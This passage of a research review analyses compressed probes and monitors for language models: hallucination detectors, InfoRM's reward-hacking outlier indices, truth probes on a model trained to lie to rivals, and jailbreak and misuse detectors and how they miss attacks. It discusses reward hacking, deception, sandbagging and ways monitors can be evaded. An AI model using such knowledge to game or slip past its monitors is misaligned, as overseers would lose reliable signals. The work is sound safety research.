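| LLaVA-v1.5, M-HalDetect | 82.35 | 71.91 | 69.80 |
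| Qwen2.5-VL, M-HalDetect | 80.79 | 67.34 | 71.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 96.40 | 92.11 | 95.89 |

The losses of 4 to 13 points without the KL term are much larger than the lead over DHCP and are unlikely to all be due to chance, so the term clearly helps this detector. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information bottleneck is crucial, but the results can also be explained more simply by an oversized network overfitting. Without the term, the detector did worse on Qwen2.5-VL than a probe that saw only the last layer, even though it had the outputs of 28 layers. The ablation shows that the encoder needs regularization, but it doesn't include dropout, stronger weight decay or a plain low-rank layer of the same width, so it can't show that the encoder needs this particular kind.

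The KL term also both penalizes large values, by adding ½βμ² to the loss for each number in the code, and keeps the noise effective. Without the term, the classification loss pushes the encoder to spread the means and shrink the standard deviations until the noise no longer matters. Removing the term therefore removes both the penalty and the effect of the noise. A run with a penalty on large values and no noise would show which of the two helps. If it did equally well, the detector's performance would not depend on a limit on information, since a noiseless code has no such limit.

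VIB-Probe did well only when it had both input from every layer and the KL regularizer. With only layers 9 to 24 of LLaVA-v1.5, its AUPRC on M-HalDetect fell to 69.18, about the same as the simple probe's. With only layers 17 to 32, it fell to 65.94. With every layer but no KL regularizer, it was 71.91, not much better than the simple probe's.

### How many bits the penalty allows

Zhang and colleagues say that the bottleneck filters out irrelevant information. They don't report the rate, but the value of β implies an upper limit on it.

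The encoder always has the option of giving up. It can send every answer to the same standard normal distribution, which makes the KL term zero and leaves the classifier to guess. With balanced labels, guessing costs ln 2, or 0.693 nats per answer. If training ends with a lower total loss than that, then

0.0003 × rate < 0.693

and the rate is below 2,310 nats, or 3,333 bits. This is hardly a limit at all, since 256 numbers of 16 bits each can hold at most 4,096 bits anyway. A good classifier lowers it somewhat. With a classification loss of 0.3 nats, for example, the rate must be below 1,310 nats. On M-HalDetect, where guessing costs 0.562 nats because only a quarter of the passages are hallucinated, the limit is 1,870 nats.

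The actual rate may be much lower, but even the roughly 100 bits that Alemi and colleagues measured on MNIST would leave room for the image's topic or the question's wording. Zhang and colleagues could support the claim about filtering by reporting the rate and by training a second probe to predict from the code something irrelevant, such as the image's brightness.

### Altered images and new tasks

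Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened the test images without retraining the detectors. The table shows the AUPRC for LLaVA-v1.5 before and after these changes.

| Detector | POPE, original | POPE, altered | COCO-Caption, original | COCO-Caption, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 94.50 | 77.46 | 62.56 | 54.10 |
| DHCP | 94.53 | 83.63 | 64.99 | 58.58 |
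| VIB-Probe | 96.96 | 87.30 | 66.51 | 64.81 |

VIB-Probe's performance dropped the least. It lost 1.7 points on captions, compared with 6.4 for DHCP. The difference was small on POPE, where VIB-Probe lost 9.7 points and DHCP lost 10.9.

Zhang and colleagues also trained detectors on one part of POPE and tested them on the other benchmarks. The simple probe's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, while VIB-Probe lost less. They interpret this as evidence that the bottleneck extracts signals of hallucination that stay the same across datasets. However, neither experiment included the version without the KL term, so crediting the bottleneck for the whole detector's measured gains in transfer and robustness is an interpretation.

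The detector can also intervene. When a token's score is too high, the system finds the 5% of heads that affect the score most, turns down those that raise it and generates the token again. With LLaVA-v1.5, this cut the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object from 59.3% to 44.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best competing method. This suggests that the detector picks up something the model uses, which accuracy alone cannot show. But the adjustment is very small, since a head that contributes 10 to the score keeps 99% of its output. The system also draws the token a second time, so the experiment needs a control that redraws it without adjusting the heads. Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

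### A reward model with a bottleneck

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward hacking occurs when the chatbot finds answers that the reward model overrates, such as padded or needlessly cautious ones.

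Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to prevent this with a variational bottleneck. A language model reads the answer, and an added layer computes means and standard deviations for a code of 128 numbers. A small network then computes the reward r from the noisy code. For each pair of answers, training minimizes

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function. The best results came with β = 0.1, more than 300 times the value in VIB-Probe. Guessing again costs 0.693 nats, so if training does better than that, the two KL terms add up to less than 6.93 nats, or 10 bits. That is an average of 5 bits per answer. InfoRM's penalty therefore does imply a small budget, at least on average over the training pairs and while the noise is on.

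Miao and colleagues ran a simulation in which a reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the judge in place of humans. The judge labelled the training data for smaller reward models, and in one version the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. When a chatbot was trained with an ordinary reward model, the predicted reward kept rising while the judge's score fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising. This is good evidence that InfoRM reduces reward hacking, because the judge's score measures the outcome directly.

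Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four language models. On benchmarks unlike the training data, InfoRM predicted the preferred answer more often than an ordinary reward model in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points (2.0 on average). On held-out data from the training source, the average gain was 0.3 points, and InfoRM did slightly worse in four of eight comparisons. One would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removed spurious cues. But InfoRM also has a nonlinear network where the ordinary model has a single linear layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

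With GPT-4 as the judge, chatbots trained on InfoRM clearly beat those trained on an ordinary reward model alone. However, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot's word choices close to those of its starting version. Against chatbots trained on an ordinary reward model with this penalty, InfoRM chatbots lost more often than they won on prompts that test harmlessness for two of the four models. They won 29.7% of the comparisons and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and won 25.1% and lost 27.3% with Llama 3.

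Miao and colleagues also point out that InfoRM led to shorter answers. Human judges often prefer detailed answers, and ordinary reward models can mistake this for a preference for long ones, so Miao and colleagues see the shorter answers as evidence that InfoRM filters out length. The shorter answers are a measured benefit, and they show that the reward no longer favored length as strongly. But the code may still reveal length if it keeps the amount of detail, because detailed answers are usually longer.

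Both papers add a theorem that bounds InfoRM's generalization gap. As printed, the bound contains the logarithm of the information in the code, so it is zero for a code that holds exactly one unit of information and undefined for a code that holds less. This cannot be right, because the memorizing encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues holds at most 1 bit and has a gap of 0.5. Neither paper computes the bound for a trained model.

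### From outliers to a warning

Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to encode answers that a chatbot gave before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the later answers had codes that lay among those of the earlier answers, but the codes of answers that looked like reward hacking tended to lie far outside. InfoRM's use as a monitor relies on this difference.

In 2024 they measured this with the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). A clustering algorithm sorts the later answers into groups C₁, C₂ and so on. If dᵢ is the distance from the center of group i to the nearest earlier answer, then

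CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| dᵢ

where |Cᵢ| is the number of answers in the group. Suppose 90 answers form a group 0.1 away from the earlier ones and 10 answers form a group 8 away. The CSI is then 9 + 80 = 89, nearly all of it from the ten outliers. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping the training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

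The CSI has no natural scale and doubles if the operator tests twice as many answers. It can also miss scattered outliers. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, leaves isolated points out of its groups, but standard software gives them all the same label, and the published pseudocode treats every label as a group. Two outliers at +8 and −8 would then have their joint center at 0, in the middle of the normal answers.

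The 2025 paper replaces the CSI with a statistical test for each answer. Let μ be the average code of the earlier answers and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much the codes vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new code s is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance d measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. A shift of 1 adds 100 to d² where the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.25 where it is 2. If the earlier codes follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which for codes of 128 numbers has an average of 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of ordinary answers. The test flags answers above that threshold, and the share of flagged answers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

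Without reward hacking, the MOP should be about 1%, but two steps described in footnotes make this figure unreliable. Miao and colleagues first apply a further mapping to the codes, which makes hacked answers stand out more. They also remove codes outside a central region so that the rest look more normally distributed. If this removes the most extreme ordinary answers from the reference set, the estimated variation will be too small, and new ordinary answers will seem more unusual than they are. An operator could find the real false-alarm rate by running the test on earlier answers not used to fit μ and Σ.

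### GPT-4 as the reference

To check the indices, Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 label which answers were hacked, instructing it to look for heavy repetition, unnecessary refusal and straying from the question. In 2025 they compared these labels with the Mahalanobis distances for four language models and 15 datasets. The answers GPT-4 labeled as hacked consistently had larger distances.

The InfoRM papers present this evidence as plots and give no AUROC or error rates for the flags. The plots show that the CSI responds to the three faults GPT-4 looked for, so a short, relevant but false answer would not count as hacked. The 2024 simulations had a better reference because the judge's score was available throughout, but the published CSI curves come from runs without such a judge.

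Both papers also say that outliers reveal reward hacking only in InfoRM's codes and not in the activations of an ordinary reward model. Their evidence is a pair of two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which preserve which points are neighbors but not how far apart distant points are. No one has yet measured how much the bottleneck contributes to the warning. A fairer comparison would reduce the ordinary model's activations to 128 principal components, apply the same Mahalanobis test and compare the error rates.

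### How compression can hide or expose an outlier

There is a good reason why compression might help. Suppose a hacked answer differs from ordinary ones by six standard deviations in one direction and is typical in all others. The deviation adds 36 to d². How often the test catches it depends on how many directions it has to cover:

| Directions in the test | Threshold for d² | Chance of a flag |
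|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,310 | 3% |
| 128 | 168 | 40% |
| 15 | 31 | 95% |

With 4,096 directions, ordinary variation hides the deviation, and removing irrelevant directions reveals it. But if the encoder removes the one direction that contains the deviation, the chance of a flag falls to 1%, the same as for any ordinary answer.

InfoRM uses human choices to learn which information to keep. If the judges never noticed a fault, such as a convincing lie, information about it does not help predict their choices, and the penalty pushes the encoder to drop it. The index is therefore most likely to miss reward hacking that people also miss.

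The Mahalanobis distance may also bring back information that the penalty had suppressed. Suppose one number in the code has noise with a standard deviation of 1, while its mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01 across ordinary answers. The encoder has then almost discarded whatever that number represents. An answer whose mean is 0.1 from the average would look normal with the noise included, but without it the answer lies ten standard deviations out. InfoRM's formula for the reward includes the noise, but its formula for the outlier test does not. In a comparison on Llama 2, the Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked answers clearly, while Euclidean distance and the angle between codes did not. This would make sense if the hacked answers stood out in directions with very little variation, and the bottleneck may have tried to discard some of those directions. Repeating the test with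 the noise included would show whether it relies on suppressed information.

### Training against the index

Miao and colleagues use the MOP to choose β. The MOP rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when β was 0.1 or more. Because each β produces a different code, a low MOP can mean either that the chatbot behaves well or that a heavily compressed code no longer captures the chatbot's faults. GPT-4 also preferred the chatbot trained with β = 0.1, which supports the first explanation for that setting.

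They also subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward, so that the chatbot learns to avoid outliers. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots better. With Llama 3 on harmlessness prompts, the version with this penalty won 43.6% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 17.9%. They argue that the penalty amounts to assuming the worst plausible reward for unfamiliar answers. This argument requires that the reward be linear in the code and that the preference data come from the chatbot's own earlier answers, but InfoRM's reward is nonlinear and the data came from a public collection by Anthropic. The argument also doesn't depend on how many bits the code retains.

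After such training, a low MOP is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the chatbot has learned to keep it low. The chatbot may have stopped hacking the reward, or it may have moved to hacks that the code does not register. The MOP is more informative when it is used only for monitoring. In one such test, Miao and colleagues trained a chatbot on an ordinary reward model and used the MOP to decide when to stop. On two sets of prompts, GPT-4 rated the result above that of training with the usual penalty on word choices.

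## Compressed probes on data unlike their training data

A monitor can score perfectly on data like its training data and still rely on a cue that fails on other data. VIB-Probe lost less accuracy than a simple probe on new benchmarks, but the test had no control to show whether the bottleneck was the reason. Whether compression can remove such a cue depends on the training data, as a small example shows.

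### Two cues that agree in training

Suppose a language model's system prompt contains a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. A monitor has to read the true bit from the model's activations, which also encode a second bit, the answer the model should give. If the monitor's designer has labelled only conversations with allies, the two bits are equal in every training example.

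The label is the true bit, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. The table compares three codes the monitor could use.

| The code keeps | Information about the label | Information about the activations | Correct with allies | Correct with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| The prescribed answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | depends on the classifier |

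Keeping both bits retains no more information than keeping one, because the second is a copy of the first in the training data. All three codes score 1 − β under the objective I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), so no choice of β favours the true bit. The variational version doesn't favour it either. Which code the probe learns then depends on factors outside the objective, such as the starting weights or which bit has the larger effect on the activations. A test on held-out conversations with allies cannot reveal which code it learned.

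Adding labelled conversations with rivals to the training set makes the true bit more informative about the label than the prescribed answer. If these conversations make up 1% of the set, the prescribed answer carries only 0.92 bits about the label, while the true bit still carries 1. If they make up half, the prescribed answer carries none. But a designer who has never caught the model deceiving anyone has no such conversations to label.

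### Truth probes on a model trained to deceive

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) ran this game with real models. Each prompt assigned two random letters to the values 0 and 1, so a probe could not succeed just by reading which letter the model was about to produce. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals until it lied in every rival trial tested. The probes were ordinary logistic regressions without a bottleneck, on the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.

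On rival trials, probes fitted only to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, while probes fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000. An AUROC near zero means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. The prescribed answer in rival trials is always the opposite of the truth, so the ally-fitted probes necessarily scored 0.994 as detectors of that answer, which means they were tracking something close to it. Jayabahu concludes that a truth probe's score below 0.5 does not by itself show that a model has stopped representing the truth.

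The probes fitted to both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples (700 instead of roughly 350), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two cues. It does show that the truth was still readable. The prompt also states the bit, so the better probe may have read a copy of it. In a harder version, a Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial then did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

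The probes did not always follow the same cue. Jayabahu trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same task twice, with different step sizes and batch sizes, and the probes fitted on allies scored 0.056 on the first model and 0.815 on the second. The second model had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit.

Even changing the prompt used to fit a probe could reverse its predictions. On a Llama model that deceived because its system prompt told it to, a probe refitted to one variant of the prompt scored 0.080 on rival trials. A probe fitted to a reference prompt and then left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials.

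### Changing the width

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tests compression in the simplest way, by varying the width of the bottleneck and keeping everything else the same. Its probes flag harmful requests before the model answers. Each probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, reduces them to between 64 and 1,024 numbers, and classifies the result. Doda trained the probes only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 900 jailbreaks, which used role play or similar framing to hide harmful requests that were not in the training data.

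At a width of 64, the probes caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests in the test set. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks they caught at each width.

| Width | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| 128 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 58.2 |
| 256 | 75.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 |
| 512 | 76.3 | 91.9 | 56.2 |
| 1,024 | 78.0 | 87.6 | 55.7 |

More compression hurt on Llama, helped on OLMo and had no consistent effect on Mistral. Doda reports these rates at a fixed threshold but doesn't give the false alarm rate at each width, so some of the differences may come from probes that flagged more prompts of every kind. At a width of 64, the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of questions that only sound dangerous. If both steps of the probe are linear, as Doda's description suggests, probes of all these widths can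 compute the same scores, and changing the width affects only how training arrives at them.

Doda also measured how much of the difference between groups of prompts passed through the 64-number bottleneck. For Llama, the bottleneck kept 9.0% of the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts (as a share of squared length), but only 3.5% of the difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. For a random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, the average would be 1.6%. The bottleneck had thus mainly kept what separated the two training classes and little of what would have helped detect the missed jailbreaks.

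### Choosing what to keep

In Yoo and Skapars's deception probes, two codes of the same size could transfer very differently. Searching for directions with labelled examples of each new kind of deception raised the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging and from 0.706 to 0.929 on the simulated trader's reports. Taking the same number of directions in order of variance scored far lower on both tests. It matched the search only on a follow-up question to the trader, where the full probe already reached 0.874.

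Yoo and Skapars also ranked the directions by how heavily a probe trained on role-playing answers relied on them. Probes using only the top-ranked directions transferred about as well as probes using all of them. The label that would define relevance in a bottleneck therefore did not identify the directions that transfer.

Selecting directions with a language model worked somewhat better, even though the model saw no data from the new tests. It rated the directions, with instructions to give low ratings to those that reflected surface cues or task-specific wording. On the trader's reports, using the 19 directions it rated highest closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search. On sandbagging, using them closed only 25% of the gap, raising the AUROC to 0.662. The ratings added knowledge about deception that the training labels lacked. The 19 directions with the most variance did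 much worse on both tests. All these results come from one model and one training set, with only 59 clearly honest answers and 172 clearly deceptive ones.

Another way to choose is to use features that people can interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations as up to a million features. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression on the raw activations.

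They tested whether practitioners would benefit from having sparse probes as an extra option. For each task, they picked the probe with the best validation score, first from the ordinary probes alone and then with the sparse ones added, and compared the test scores of the two picks. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding sparse probes also brought no average gain when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on partly mislabelled data, sparse probes showed no advantage over logistic regression.

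Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test data for eight tasks, for example by translating the text into another language. A sparse probe with fixed settings generalized worse overall than logistic regression on the raw activations. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The description was accurate for the original data but did not indicate that the feature would fail in French.

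Removing features that another language model judged spurious improved the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift in the data had reduced it. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that did not generalize to the new data.

One result favours narrow probes. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the original labels. On these disputed sentences, a single sparse feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 features, which agreed much more often than ordinary logistic regression. This may be because a narrow probe has less capacity to learn labelling mistakes. Across the whole dataset, however, all three probes agreed with the vote about equally often.

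### Surface patterns in uncompressed probes

Probes without a bottleneck fail just as badly on new data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-token activations of seven models to recognize malicious requests. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the training sources. It fell to between 0% and 43% on two new collections that contained only harmful requests, but was between 79% and 95% on a new collection of harmless prompts. The classifiers therefore failed mostly by labeling harmful requests as harmless.

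Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions to change their structure, the classifiers labeled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The classifiers therefore relied heavily on the form of a request. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as one about how to kill a Python process, which suggests they also relied on individual words.

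Simple word counts were almost as accurate as the probes on data from the training sources. This shows that a probe could do well on the training data by detecting particular words instead of recognizing harm, though it doesn't prove that the probes used the same words. Nothing about a bottleneck would rule out this shortcut if it predicted the training label just as well.

Doda's probes caught at least 96% of the harmful requests in both AdvBench and HarmBench, while Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, caught at most 42% and 29%, respectively. The model's activations must therefore contain enough information for a probe to detect most of these requests. The two studies used different classifiers and different training prompts, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap.

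### Compression across tokens

A monitor can also lose a signal by combining the tokens of a prompt badly. A linear probe that averages over tokens reduces the whole prompt to one vector before scoring it. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens and an attack raises the scores of 100 of them by 10 each, the average rises by only about 0.001. This explains why the averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues missed nearly every cyberattack request buried in a very long prompt.

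To address this, they selected a probe that combines tokens differently. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest window score. Although it was trained only on shorter prompts, it nearly matched a probe trained on long ones.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
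| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, best ten-token window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.4% | 7.76% |

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to evade detection. Different probes did best on different kinds of data, and Kramár and colleagues concluded that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their changes to the architecture and training data did not limit the information in the probe's code.

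Doda found a similar problem with reading only the last token. In 87 of the jailbreaks that the Llama probe missed, the original harmful request was still recognizable as a block of text. The probe's highest score within that block averaged 0.998, but its score on the last token of the prompt averaged 0.174. Taking the highest score over the whole prompt caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

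Doda therefore reduced every token of the user's text to 64 principal components and compared how well a model of harmful sequences and a model of harmless ones fit the result. This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. It used as many numbers per token as the narrowest probe but read the whole sequence. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector. The harmless test prompts lacked the jailbreaks' misleading framing, so the method may partly detect that framing. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates would settle this.

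### Adding several training environments

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives the best theoretical reason to expect a bottleneck to help on new kinds of data. The paper divides the training data into environments, such as sets of photographs taken in different places. Invariant features determine the label by the same rule in every environment, while the relation between spurious features and the label can change.

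In their simplest example, an invariant bit equals the label, and a spurious bit agrees with the label, say, 90% of the time. A classifier can give some weight to both bits without making training errors, but it will fail if the spurious feature later takes more extreme values. A code that keeps both bits has 1.47 bits of entropy, and one that keeps only the invariant bit has 1 bit. A code that keeps only the spurious bit also has 1 bit of entropy but causes errors in 10% of cases. The lowest-entropy code without errors therefore drops the spurious bit.

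The bottleneck works here because the spurious bit sometimes disagrees with the invariant one, so encoding it as well takes an extra 0.47 bits. In Jayabahu's ally trials the two cues always agreed, so dropping one would not have saved any bits.

A bottleneck can also favour the wrong cue. Suppose two invariant bits together predict the label 75% of the time, while a single spurious bit predicts it 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another. The spurious bit has lower entropy than the invariant pair and predicts the label more accurately. Ahuja and colleagues exclude it with an invariance constraint, which requires one classifier on top of the code to be the best possible in every training environment. The spurious bit violates this constraint because the odds of the label given that bit differ between environments. Their combined method then chooses the lowest-entropy code among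 those that predict well and satisfy the constraint.

They prove two results for linear models, counting a method as successful if its error stays as low as label noise allows in every new environment that the assumptions permit. In classification problems where the invariant features contain all the available information about the label, the bottleneck succeeds with or without the invariance constraint, while the constraint alone fails. In regression problems where spurious features add information, the constraint succeeds with or without the bottleneck, while the bottleneck alone fails, so only the combination succeeds in both kinds of problem.

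They compared the same training with and without each part. The table gives accuracy in new environments. In the two versions of MNIST, the digits' color predicts the label in training but not in the test.

| Dataset | Neither (%) | Bottleneck (%) | Invariance (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, digit gives full information | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colored MNIST, color adds information | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
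| Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The bottleneck alone improved on ordinary training on all four datasets. This is better evidence than VIB-Probe's transfer result because only the penalty changed. However, Ahuja and colleagues penalized the variance of the representation as a stand-in for its entropy. The gains therefore support a variance penalty, as Amjad and Geiger's view of the bottleneck would suggest, but do not show that reducing entropy itself caused them.

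The combination was also less reliable than the theorems suggest. On an artificial classification task with three training environments, both the combination and the bottleneck alone reduced the error from 0.42 to zero. With six environments, the error was 0.02 with the bottleneck alone, 0.37 with ordinary training, and 0.43 with the combination.

### Cues that survive both tests

Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, constructed two cases in which combining an invariance constraint with an information bottleneck fails. In one, the invariant feature takes six equally likely values, so keeping it requires 2.58 bits. A spurious feature has two values and requires only 1 bit. It predicts the label perfectly in both training environments, so it satisfies the invariance constraint, and the bottleneck selects it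 because it requires fewer bits. In the new environment its relationship to the label reverses, and every prediction is wrong. A nonlinear encoder could reduce the invariant feature to its sign, which also requires 1 bit, but that would only restore the tie between the two features.

In their other case, one training environment contains only negative examples and the other only positive ones, which is similar to how researchers often assemble data for misuse probes. A code that records only the environment has zero entropy within each environment and predicts every training label, but it is wrong half the time on new data. Wang and colleagues, for example, took harmless and harmful prompts from separate collections. If a designer treated each collection as an environment, the combined method could learn a code that only identifies which collection a prompt came from.

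As a remedy, Deng and Jia propose counterfactual supervision, which is information about how the label would change if particular features changed. This can work even with a single environment. For a deception monitor, it would mean checking whether an answer still counts as deceptive after, for example, its topic or length changes. Like Jayabahu's rival trials, such labels add information that the original training set lacked.

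### Whether monitor datasets meet the assumptions

The classification theorem of Ahuja and colleagues assumes that the monitor's input is a reversible linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, and that one linear rule on the invariant features gives the label in every environment, with the same rate of labelling errors. Nobody has shown this for deception. The search by Yoo and Skapars offers some support, since a rule fitted to role-playing answers also worked fairly well on sandbagging, but only after they had used labelled examples of sandbagging to find the right directions.

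New kinds of deception are likely to violate another assumption, that the invariant features take only values that already occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can guarantee success if this assumption fails and a gap separates the two classes in training. Several boundaries then fit the training data equally well, and new examples may fall where those boundaries disagree. Deng and Jia show that their method works under the weaker condition that every linear rule optimal for the invariant features in training remains optimal for the new data. A designer can't check that condition without knowing what the new data look like.

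The theorem also requires spurious features to have some variation of their own. A designer can check this for suspected cues without training a bottleneck, by looking for honest and deceptive answers of similar length, on the same topic and with the same prescribed response. If a cue always matches the label, the designer needs new examples in which it does not. This check does not help with cues nobody has thought of.

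Finally, few monitors have enough environments to train on. Yoo and Skapars used one source of training answers. The regression theorem, which covers cases where spurious features add information, requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions. For 4,096 activations, that is more than 8,192 separate datasets, and even a monitor with only 15 inputs would need more than 30. Bounds for a fixed distribution also don't cover a model whose activations change through later training. In tests reported in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), such training lowered the AUROC of unchanged probes by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases.

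## Discrete and textual bottlenecks with a fixed capacity

A variational bottleneck limits information only while the monitor keeps adding noise. If a bottleneck can send only a fixed set of messages, its limit holds with or without noise and doesn't need to be estimated. Two recent designs with such a limit are Safe Transformer, which inserts a safety bit into a language model, and natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English.

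### Counting the possible messages

If a code Z has K possible values, its entropy is highest when all K are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ K. For any input X and any encoder,

I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log₂ K

There are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so one such text holds at most 100 × log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 1,560 bits. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, about 42 times as much.

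The cap is loose for readable text because most token sequences are not English. A developer can tighten it by using a language model to compress a sample of explanations. If the compressed sample averages 3 bits per token, a 100-token explanation holds at most about 300 bits on average.

The cap also applies to each message separately. If every token of a 1,000-token transcript gets its own 100-token explanation, the explanations together can hold up to 1.56 million bits, while the transcript can hold at most 15,600. The cap then no longer limits what an auditor could learn about the transcript.

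### A safety bit between two halves of a model

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) inserted a bottleneck halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An encoder reads the whole prompt and computes a safety bit s, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, along with some extra bits u. A linear layer turns s and u into a vector r. An attention block then combines r with h, the output of the lower layers. Here h determines the attention weights and r supplies the values. The upper layers use the result to generate the answer.

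Training had two stages:

1. With the original model frozen, the encoder learned to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them safe. A KL penalty pushed each extra bit toward an even coin flip.
2. The researchers paired each of 9,000 prompts with a helpful answer (s = 1) and a refusal (s = 0), then trained the upper layers to produce the response that matched s. Since the prompt was the same, only s indicated which response to give.

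Either the encoder or an operator sets s during use. The table shows results on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts resemble its 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Complied with safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Operator sets s = 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Operator sets s = 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Encoder sets s | 32.8% | 99.5% |

Setting s to 0 always produced a refusal, so the bit controls behaviour, unlike a probe's score. But the encoder used the bit poorly on these prompts. If safe and unsafe prompts were equally common, and every failure to comply counted as a refusal, the refusals would carry 0.17 bits of information about whether a prompt is unsafe, compared with 0.15 for the original model's refusals. The encoder had perfectly separated safe from unsafe held-out prompts drawn from its training sources, but its safe and unsafe training prompts came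 from different collections, so it could have learned features of the collections instead of harm.

Across three sets of harmful questions and four ways of presenting them, the average success rate of attacks on the model fell from 24.1% to 2.2%. One kind of attack, which added a suffix to adversarially written questions, still succeeded 20.4% of the time, compared with only 5.8% against a model fine-tuned on the same helpful answers without the bottleneck. Feng and colleagues suggest that the suffix shifted the encoder's safety score. The changes to the model also reduced its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 36.1% to 24.0%.

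### Information that bypasses the safety bit

Feng and colleagues say that the extra bits preserve the content needed for an answer. In use, however, the program draws these bits at random, independently of the prompt, so they carry no information about it. In one test, ten random draws gave nine different answers to a request for health tips, but the same answer each time to a question about the capital of France. The whole code therefore holds at most 1 bit about the prompt, far too little to specify an answer, so the rest of the information needed must reach the upper layers through h.

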